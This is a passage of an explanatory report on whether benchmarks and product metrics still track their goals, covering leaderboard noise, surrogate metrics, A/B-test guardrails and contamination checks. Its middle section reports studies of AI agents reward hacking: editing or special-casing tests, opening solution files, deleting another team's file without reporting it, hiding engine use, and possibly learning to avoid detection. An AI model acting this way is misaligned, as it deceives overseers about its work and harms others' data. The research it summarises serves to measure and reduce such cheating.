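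In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models mostly kept their order. Models that did better on the old test usually had a slightly larger lead on the new one. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had learned the most from earlier scores. Recht and colleagues thought the drop probably came from slightly harder images.

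Luck alone could not have caused such a large drop either. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Even the best of 10,000 equally good models would score only about 0.75 points above its true accuracy by chance.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt builds a general argument on results like these. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) addresses the common objections to them, including Goodhart's law. A page of the same name from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains part of his answer, which is that models often keep their ranking on a new test even when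 their scores change. The strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web material to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible, apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, these ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The ImageNot experiment is good evidence that a benchmark can identify better designs even if its scores are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. It is less reassuring about Chatbot Arena, because every design in the experiment learned from the same data, whereas companies enter Arena with finished models trained on different data. Some companies have also prepared for the site's questions far more than others, so a ranking can reflect preparation as well as quality.

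Small differences in rank may also be due to chance. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even before allowing for private testing. One of the other three leads would no longer be significant if the developer had privately tested as few as three versions. A lead on a later version of the leaderboard remained significant after every correction they tried. Neighbours among hundreds of models are bound to have similar scores, so the ranking could still separate good models from poor ones.

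Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a model is ready for use. Even when a ranking is reliable, its top model may be too unreliable for a hospital, for example. To find out, the hospital needs an absolute measure of how well the model performs on the hospital's own tasks, and absolute scores transfer poorly from one test to another.

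### Specialising in whatever is tested

Developers can also distort a ranking by concentrating on the kinds of task that the test includes, even without memorising answers or selecting versions that scored well by chance. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high published score.

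They prove that an evaluator who announces a fixed but incomplete set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society. The developer has no reason to work on anything outside the set, even if the individual questions stay secret, because it still knows which kinds of task will be tested.

The proposed remedy is to choose the tasks at random and not reveal in advance which ones will count. The developer then does best by preparing for every task it thinks might come up. Developers often know of tasks the evaluator has never thought of, and may prepare for those too. The evaluator's loss, compared with the best possible model, depends on how far the developer's guess about the tasks differs from what society needs.

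The protection weakens as the developer sees more results. Suppose that the evaluator publishes its score on k random tasks in each round, and that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which of F possible tasks matter. After t rounds, the evaluator's loss is at most:

4B · kt / (kt + F)

Here B is the largest gap in score between two models on any task. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula's upper limit on the loss is useless once it reaches B. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 tested each week, that happens after about 17 weeks. Testing five a week would delay this to about 67 weeks but double the random error in each score. The actual loss could be much smaller than the limit.

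Truong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator must keep finding and adding kinds of task it had missed. New questions of the same kinds are not enough, because the developer eventually learns what to expect. Arena receives new questions every day, which makes memorisation difficult, but they come from people who choose to visit the site, so a company that studies those people can still specialise in pleasing them.

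## AI systems that exploit the scoring itself

An AI agent can raise its score by its own actions during a test, for instance by altering the program that checks its work. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. By contrast, a company that enters 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena does so deliberately. Contamination can also be accidental, but a contaminated model only repeats what it saw in training.

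*Reward hacking* is when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions an early case from a 1998 paper, in which a program was trained by trial and error to land simulated aircraft. The program learned to apply a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero. It got a perfect score for landings that would have wrecked a real plane.

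### How training can reinforce it

Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its successful attempts. If an exploit passes the check, training reinforces it just as it would a real solution. Over-optimising a reward model is the same process, except that the score comes from a learned model instead of a program.

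Suppose that on some hard tasks, honest attempts pass 10% of the time and exploits pass 90% of the time. At first, the model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, but exploits make up about 8% of its passes. If each round of training makes the share of exploits among the model's attempts match their share of its previous passes, that share rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. On easy tasks, where honest attempts pass just as often as exploits, the share would stay at 1%. Real training moves in smaller steps but pushes in the same direction.

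Models can also carry this behaviour beyond the tasks where they learned it. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models trained in simple, easily exploited environments later exploited more complex ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

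### Tests that no honest answer can pass

Cheating is hard to count because an exploit and a real solution both produce a pass. Zhong and colleagues addressed this by changing the tests to contradict the instructions. If the instructions are to write a function that adds two numbers, for example, an altered test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. Any model that passes must have ignored the instructions.

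ImpossibleBench altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench so that the tests contradicted the instructions. Its prompts told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Some models edited the tests anyway, while others wrote code that made an exception for the tested case.

In one version, the researchers changed one expected answer in the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Some of the SWE-bench cases may have been honest misunderstandings, because the model could have mistaken the altered test for one of SWE-bench's unstated requirements. In the other version, the researchers kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it, so no honest solution could pass both, however the model read the instructions. GPT-5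 still cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores each of 20 models by its average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

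OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Chance cannot explain the gap between the first and last models, but the order near the top is much less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

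### Why the rates are not comparable

ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating on tasks that have no honest solution. Gray Swan's measure also covers harm to other people's work, which might not affect a benchmark score. A model with a 50% rate on one test is therefore not necessarily worse than a model with a 10% rate on the other.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran the same models on several benchmarks. For their own benchmark, they took 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands, and put the solution and the scoring tests in a folder the agent could open. Software recorded every access to those files. Five models that were given no warning opened them in 23% to 48% of runs.

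Four of the five models also took two other tests, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. They cheated on 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the folder test but least often on ImpossibleBench.

Whether opening the folder was cheating is also debatable. A note inside it explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The software counted this the same as secret copying.

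Reported cheating rates can differ widely even on a single benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It counted a run as cheating if the model searched the web for published solutions or looked for the answer in the test's own files. When given no instructions about cheating, models tried it in 33.0% of runs and passed that way in about 15%. An earlier review by NIST, a US government agency, covered old logs from other projects and counted only successful cheating, which it found in about 0.3% of Cybench logs. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute rates for any model.

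### What exploits do to a score

Suppose that model A passes 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks and model B passes 770, so A leads by 3 points. Reviewers then find that 5% of A's passes, or 40 tasks, were exploits, and that all of B's passes were honest. The result depends on what they do with those 40 tasks:

| Treatment of A's 40 exploits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 80.0% | 77.0% |
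| Leave those tasks out of A's score | 79.2% | 77.0% |
| Count them as failures | 76.0% | 77.0% |

If 5% of B's passes were exploits too, counting both models' exploits as failures would leave A ahead by 2.85 points. Exploits therefore distort a comparison mainly when one model uses them more than the other. The same exploit rate also matters more at high scores. If A had scored 40% and B 37%, removing 5% of A's passes would lower its score by only 2 points, and A would keep its lead.

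The independent evaluator METR had to decide how to count cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) obtained an estimate of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 11.3-hour estimate put the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

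Counting cheating as failure can make a model look less able than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. In the Cybench study, models given no instruction against cheating had an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs were passes without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 8 of them without cheating, and GPT-5.5 also passed 19, 15 of them without cheating. When the researchers told the models not to cheat, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 17, all without detected cheating. The three-task difference between the models could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.8 was clearly able to solve far more than eight tasks honestly.

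### Why models do it

Some apparent cheating comes from ambiguous instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that a chess game against a strong program would test "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and did not mention it in its final report. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model could work out for itself. In five new attempts, the model never used the engine, and it lost. The change from 20 out of 20 attempts to none out of five is too large to be due to chance.

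Ambiguity cannot explain all of the cheating. GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks even though its instructions told it to stop. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it checked on its hacking tests. It also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when the institute later asked models about such actions, the models said they were wrong less than half the time. Some of those answers may reflect real misunderstanding.

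Tests that are easy to exploit make cheating more common. When Zhong and colleagues hid the SWE-bench tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Having fewer ways to cheat may also help explain GPT-5's much lower cheating rate on LiveCodeBench, where it could submit code but had no tools for editing files. But it cannot explain why models cheat at such different rates on the same tasks, as they do in Gray Swan's results.

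Training is the most likely source of those differences. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. It inferred that the details of training matter a great deal, but did not test this by comparing models trained in different ways. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models trained on automatic checks would be expected to focus on the scoring itself, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents' behaviour in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly aimed at learning how its scorer worked.

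If training rewards exploits mostly where honest work fails, models should cheat more on hard tasks. Roth and colleagues found this pattern, but Zhong and colleagues found the opposite. Both results may be right, because honest work fails on every ImpossibleBench task, simple or hard, and a model may find a shortcut faster in a simple one.

### What reduced the rates

Clearer instructions often reduced cheating a lot. With a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks. With the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain any faulty test, it cheated on 1%. Stricter prompts made much less difference on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

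Evaluators can forbid a particular exploit only if they know about it. Roth and colleagues therefore compared a general warning to avoid unintended solutions with a specific instruction not to open solution or test files. The table shows how often each model opened the files.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
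| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

The general warning roughly halved the rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase was small enough that chance could explain it. The middle column is the best guide to how models would behave when nobody has foreseen the exploit, and even the best model in that column cheated in more than a tenth of runs.

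In the Cybench study, a short instruction not to cheat reduced cheating attempts from 33.0% to 18.6% of runs. A longer one, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced them to 8.5%. Clean passes rose from 26% to 34% of runs under the longer instruction, so the models could do well without cheating. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to the test's own files. Kouremetis and colleagues say that instructions cannot replace technical controls such as cutting off internet access.

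Letting models end a task by asking for human help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests worked against all kinds of cheating, but it also lowered honest scores on the original benchmark, because models could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them preserved honest performance, but stopped only the cheating that relied on editing them.

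Rejecting a cheat after the fact is less effective when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When agents saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

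AISI argues that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental fix, but notes that developers have known about the problem for more than a year without solving it. Such training would also put optimisation pressure on the cheating rate, which is itself a proxy metric. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and warned that a much lower rate in a future model could mean the model had learned to avoid detection.

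## How product teams check that a metric still tracks its goal

Like AI evaluators, product teams need to know whether they can trust a good score. They have better tools for checking this because they can run experiments on millions of users and compare a metric with the results of hundreds of earlier tests.

### Trying a metric on changes with known effects

Before adopting a metric, a team can try it on past A/B tests whose right answer it already knows. The team recalculates the metric for each test, then counts how often it moved clearly and how often it moved in the right direction. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (Budylin, Drutsa and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial from the Russian search company Yandex, includes a collection of such experiments among the requirements for building metrics.

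*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues at Google, 2023) judged three candidate proxies against the long-term metric's results in 307 past tests of a recommendation system. A candidate gained credit when it and the long-term metric both showed a significant effect in the same direction, and lost credit when their effects went in opposite directions. One candidate gave a clear result in 37% of tests but scored 0.22 out of 1. Another scored 0.61 but gave a clear result in only 6% of tests. A weighted mixture scored 0.67 and gave a clear result in 18%.

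The long-term results are also noisy, so a good candidate metric can score badly because it doesn't match a result that was due to chance. A team can avoid this by using only cases that everyone agrees on, but those tend to be large and obvious changes. A metric that works for them may still be useless for everyday changes.

### Making the product worse on purpose

The Bing bug showed by accident that worse search results can raise queries and revenue. A team can look for such problems deliberately by making the product worse for a small random group of users. Because the team knows the change is bad, any metric that improves is either misleading or needs a longer test.

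Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, describe such an experiment at Bing. They followed 2.2 million users for 47 days in early 2011 and gave about half of them results from an older, simpler ranking program. The metrics responded at very different speeds:

| Metric | First days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries per session | Up more than 2% on day one | Still up about 1% during the first two weeks |
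| Successful queries (a click, then over 30 seconds on the page) | Down immediately | Still down |
| Sessions per user | Up for three days | Down, but not significantly until almost two weeks had passed |

Sessions per user was a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion, but for three days of an experiment it was higher for people given worse search results. Over the whole experiment, those people used Bing on 0.3% fewer days.

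That average is small partly because most people hardly noticed the change, as the first three results stayed the same for many queries. Song and colleagues therefore identified about 450 queries with much worse results, and compared roughly 5,000 people in each group who first made one of these queries after the third week. Among those who saw the bad results, sessions per user fell by 5% within a few days and by as much as 20% later. They made more distinct queries than the other group for about a week, then fewer.

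Users began to use Bing for easier tasks. The share of queries that looked for a known website, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. The click rate had dropped in the first week, but it then recovered because these queries are easy to answer. A team that watched only the click rate would have concluded that the harm was over, although the ranking was as bad as before.

Deliberate degradation gives real people a worse product, and it tests a metric against only one kind of damage. A metric that falls when search results become irrelevant may still rise when they become clickbait.

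### When a surrogate points the wrong way

If the goal takes months to measure, a team needs a *surrogate*, a short-term outcome that predicts a change's effect on the long-term one. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often want to know whether a drug works before they can count deaths. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for surrogates. Among people with the same surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment should give no further information about the long-term outcome.

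An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. A music app starts sending daily notifications, and the company uses first-week activity as a surrogate for subscribing six months later. The company assigns 1,000 people to each version.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the first week | 400 | 600 |
| Active people who subscribe after six months | 80% | 65% |
| Inactive people who subscribe after six months | 30% | 20% |
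| Total subscribers after six months | 500 | 470 |

If Prentice's condition held, the rates of 80% and 30% would apply to the new version too, and it would have 600 subscribers, but it has 470. In this example of the *surrogate paradox*, the notifications raised activity, and active people are more likely to subscribe in both versions, but subscriptions fell.

In medicine, a surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug was associated with a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

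They describe three ways the paradox can arise. First, the music app's notifications might annoy people enough to make them leave, whatever effect the notifications have on activity. Second, people with more free time might be more active and more likely to subscribe, in which case prompting busy people to open the app would not turn them into subscribers. Randomisation does not remove this problem, because the company randomises the notifications, not the activity. Third, the notifications might raise activity among some people and drive away others. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves that a test can show better average recommendations and higher retention even though the change permanently harms both. This can happen when recommendations improve a lot for one group of users and get slightly worse for another. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents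 a method for auditing an existing proxy and finding the groups in which it fails.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must be associated with better outcomes, the change must shift the surrogate upwards, and the change must not worsen the outcome among people with the same surrogate value. The music app fails only the last condition, which a company can't check without waiting for the long-term outcome.

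### The surrogate index

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a change does. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues therefore proposed combining many short-term outcomes into a *surrogate index*. A company trains a model on older data to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term ones. It then applies the model to everyone in a new A/B test and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

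*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. The new test must assign people fairly, which randomisation ensures. The short-term outcomes must satisfy Prentice's condition. The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the old data and the new test. For the music app, an index trained on the old version would predict a gain of 100 subscribers, but the company loses 30. Adding outcomes such as muted notifications might correct the error, but only if they reflected the annoyance.

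The index works well in favourable conditions. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues' paper, which drew on a workshop of experts, is more cautious about models trained on ordinary user data, because active users differ from inactive ones in many ways that no product change will alter. In Pandora's long advertising experiment, such methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

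In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a surrogate index at Netflix that used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. Decisions based on the index matched those based on the full 63 days in 95% of cases. The index identified 65% of the changes that were clear winners after 63 days, and 79% of the changes it identified as winners were confirmed. None of the changes it selected turned out to be significantly harmful.

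The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month results about 90% of the time. The three percentages together imply that only about one change in ten was a clear winner. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so some of the agreement is automatic. The index could still be worth using, because a company would need about 53% more tests to find as many winners, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that shorter tests could make room for up to 300% more.

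### Why a bad proxy can look good in past tests

A company with hundreds of past experiments can use them to find a proxy, by looking for a short-term metric that the experiments affected in the same way as the long-term metric. This avoids comparing active users with inactive ones, but the two metrics share noise because the company measures both on the same people. If chance puts slightly more heavy users in the group with the new version, clicks and retention will both look higher in that group even if the new version does nothing.

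Across many experiments, the covariance between the measured effects is therefore a sum:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

Tripuraneni and colleagues use made-up data to show how correlated noise can make a poor proxy look better than it is. The true effects on two metrics have a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or about 0.53. In real data from Google, the noise in many candidate proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term metric.

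Running more experiments does not solve the problem, because, as *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows, it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Making each experiment larger does help. With ten times as many users in each test, the correlation in Google's example would fall from 0.53 to 0.28.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, point out that people who engage more also tend to stay longer, so engagement and retention share a lot of noise. A naive comparison of past tests could therefore favour a metric that rewards clickbait, even though changes that only add clickbait will not improve retention.

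To deal with shared noise, Google's method estimates the noise within each experiment and uses a statistical model to separate it from the true effects. It then finds the mixture of metrics whose measured effect should correlate best with the true long-term effect. Chou and colleagues instead divide the users in each past Netflix experiment into separate groups. They use some groups to pick the winning version and another to measure how well that version did, so the noise that helped a version win does not also inflate its measured result.

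Researchers analysed 123 Netflix tests and estimated that a new decision rule would have increased gains in the company's main metric by 33%. Netflix adopted the rule, although the p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Removing the noise is not always the best choice, however. *The Noise Is the Signal* gives an example with two proxies, A and B:

| | A | B | Gap |
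|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of noise | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Covariance of measured effects | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better proxy, and it leads by 0.8 in the measured effects. Subtracting the noise reduces that lead to its correct value of 0.2. But the company has to estimate the measured covariance from a limited number of experiments, and subtracting the noise does not make that estimate more precise. With a lead one quarter as large, the company would need 16 times as many experiments to identify A as reliably as before.

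This happens only if better proxies also tend to share more noise with the long-term metric. They did in the online retailer Zalando's archive of 262 experiments. In simulations based on that archive, the uncorrected method ranked a pair of proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. When the researchers removed the shared noise from the simulations, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60%. At a company with a lot of clickbait, better proxies could instead tend to share less noise with the long-term metric, and correction would then be the safer choice. A company can find out which pattern it has by measuring the proxy on one random half of each experiment's users and the long-term metric on the other half.

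### Guardrails with stated limits

Guardrail metrics can catch some of the damage from pursuing a target metric. A guardrail needs a limit that the team sets in advance. "Complaints must not rise significantly" is a weak rule, because a small test may fail to detect even a large rise.

A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that a change does not worsen a metric by more than a set margin. Suppose a team will accept a fall in retention of at most 1%. In one test, retention falls by 0.2%, with a confidence interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. The change passes because the whole interval is above −1%. In a smaller test with the same measured fall, the interval runs from −1.5% to +1.1%. The change fails, even though the fall is not statistically significant, because the true loss could be more than 1%.

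*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which draws on practice at Spotify, combines several such tests into one rule. Under this rule, a company launches a change only if at least one success metric clearly improves, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no metric clearly deteriorates, and the experiment shows no sign of a fault, such as groups of unexpected sizes.

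Adding guardrails makes a harmless change more likely to be blocked. If such a change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has an 11% chance of passing them all. The team must then run larger tests, loosen the limits or drop some guardrails.

Guardrails can also become targets. A team that must not increase contacts with customer service could meet the limit by hiding the contact form. Even a team that avoids such tricks will often underestimate the loss if it keeps adjusting and retesting a change until it just passes, because this selects for lucky results. Losses from many changes can also add up, even when each change stays within its limit.

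### Holdouts that last for months or years

A holdout can reveal that accumulated loss. Statsig's *Cumulative impact versus big wins*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, says that the combined effect in a holdout is almost always smaller than the sum of the gains measured in individual tests. Part of the gap arises because companies launch the changes that scored highest, and luck inflated some of those scores.

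Long experiments can also show that a short one pointed the wrong way. Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group | Activity higher after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
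| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

In all three cases the company changed how much low-quality material people saw, and acting on the early result would have led it to show more.

Two years is a long time to wait for an answer. The longer a holdout runs, the more work engineers have to do to maintain the old version, and the longer some users go without real improvements. Companies therefore tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. The comparison also becomes harder to interpret when a company keeps updating the new version, because the result then reflects several changes. If retention falls, the company can't tell from the holdout which of them was responsible.

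### Asking users

Surveys are faster than holdouts and can measure what behaviour does not show, such as whether people regret the time they spent. In 2018, Facebook's surveys picked up complaints about feed quality while its main metric was improving. For a fair comparison, a company should survey random samples of both the holdout and everyone else.

Surveys are much less sensitive than most behavioural metrics. If 80% of users are satisfied, a company needs about 25,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop. People who have left are unlikely to reply, so satisfaction can appear to rise because the unhappiest users have gone.

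A survey is a useful check only while it is independent of the target, which the user ratings in OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update were not. People may also answer less candidly once their answers have consequences, as employers on the freelance marketplace did.

### An alert for metrics that move apart

A company can combine these checks into an automatic alert. Suppose that the music app's target is listening sessions and its slower measure is subscription renewals. In past experiments, each 1% gain in sessions came with a 0.4% gain in renewals. Each quarter, the company compares its users with a holdout and calculates how far renewals fall short of that pattern. All the figures in this table are invented:

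| Quarter | Gain in sessions | Expected gain in renewals | Measured gain in renewals (±0.5) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.8% | 1.9% | −0.2% | 2.1 |

The company has decided to raise an alert if the shortfall exceeds the margin of error, 0.5 points, for two quarters in a row. That happens in the fourth quarter. Renewals would still pass a guardrail with a 1% limit, because they have barely fallen. The alert is more sensitive because it compares renewals with what the gain in sessions should have produced.

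Requiring two quarters reduces false alarms but delays the warning by three months. The margin is also too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about the expected 0.4% gain. An alert does not identify the cause. The company may have started rewarding empty sessions, or nearly all satisfied customers may already be renewing, leaving little room for improvement. Seasonal changes are a less likely explanation because they affect the holdout too. To find the cause, the company could switch off recent changes for random groups of users and see where renewals recover.

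### When past evidence stops applying

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public, systematic evidence for the experts' view that reversals are rare. Companies usually stop a test early if the results are very bad or very good, so long experiments mostly cover changes with moderate effects. Long experiments also include few changes that looked bad at first. If some of those would have improved later, as YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did, companies may never find out.

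An archive of experiments can also contain less evidence than its size suggests, because a few experiments with unusually large effects can dominate the results. By one measure, Zalando's 262 experiments provided about as much information on a typical proxy as ten equally influential experiments would.

A proxy may also fail when a team tests a new kind of change. The experts warned that a proxy learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes to ranking. One participant described how a team might find that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then start sending notifications every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict engagement on day 60 as it had before.

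Large changes are risky for a similar reason. Bibaut and colleagues show that a proxy with fixed weights can work reasonably well even when the true relationship is curved, as long as each change has a small effect. The possible error grows with the size of the effect. If an app has only ever tested one or two notifications a week, its past experiments are little help in predicting the effect of ten a day. The experts expected short-term results to be a poor guide to new products and radical redesigns. They recommended running at least a few long experiments, which are enough to test a surrogate even if they are too few to learn one from.

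## How AI evaluators check that a benchmark still measures ability

AI evaluators can check whether a benchmark still measures ability by asking the model new questions, looking for signs that it memorised the old ones, reading its work, and comparing its scores with its performance on real jobs. They can rarely use a product team's methods because the model is already trained when they receive it, usually on data they cannot see, and there is no second copy trained without the benchmark's questions.

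### New questions that match the old ones

A model that has learned a skill should do about as well on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Evaluators can test this with a new set of questions that matches the old benchmark as closely as possible. If a model does much worse on the new set, its old score was probably inflated.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems built to match GSM8K, an existing set of school mathematics problems. People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. The researchers matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers, then tested the match with people. Shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more often than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes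 they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new problems were no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the twin. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, and the Yi and Gemma families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is roughly 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain an 8-point drop but could easily explain a 2-point one.

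Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger score drops on the new problems, which suggests memorisation. But a small drop does not show that a model never saw the GSM8K questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers. Memorisation and skill can coexist in weaker models too. Phi-2's score dropped by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

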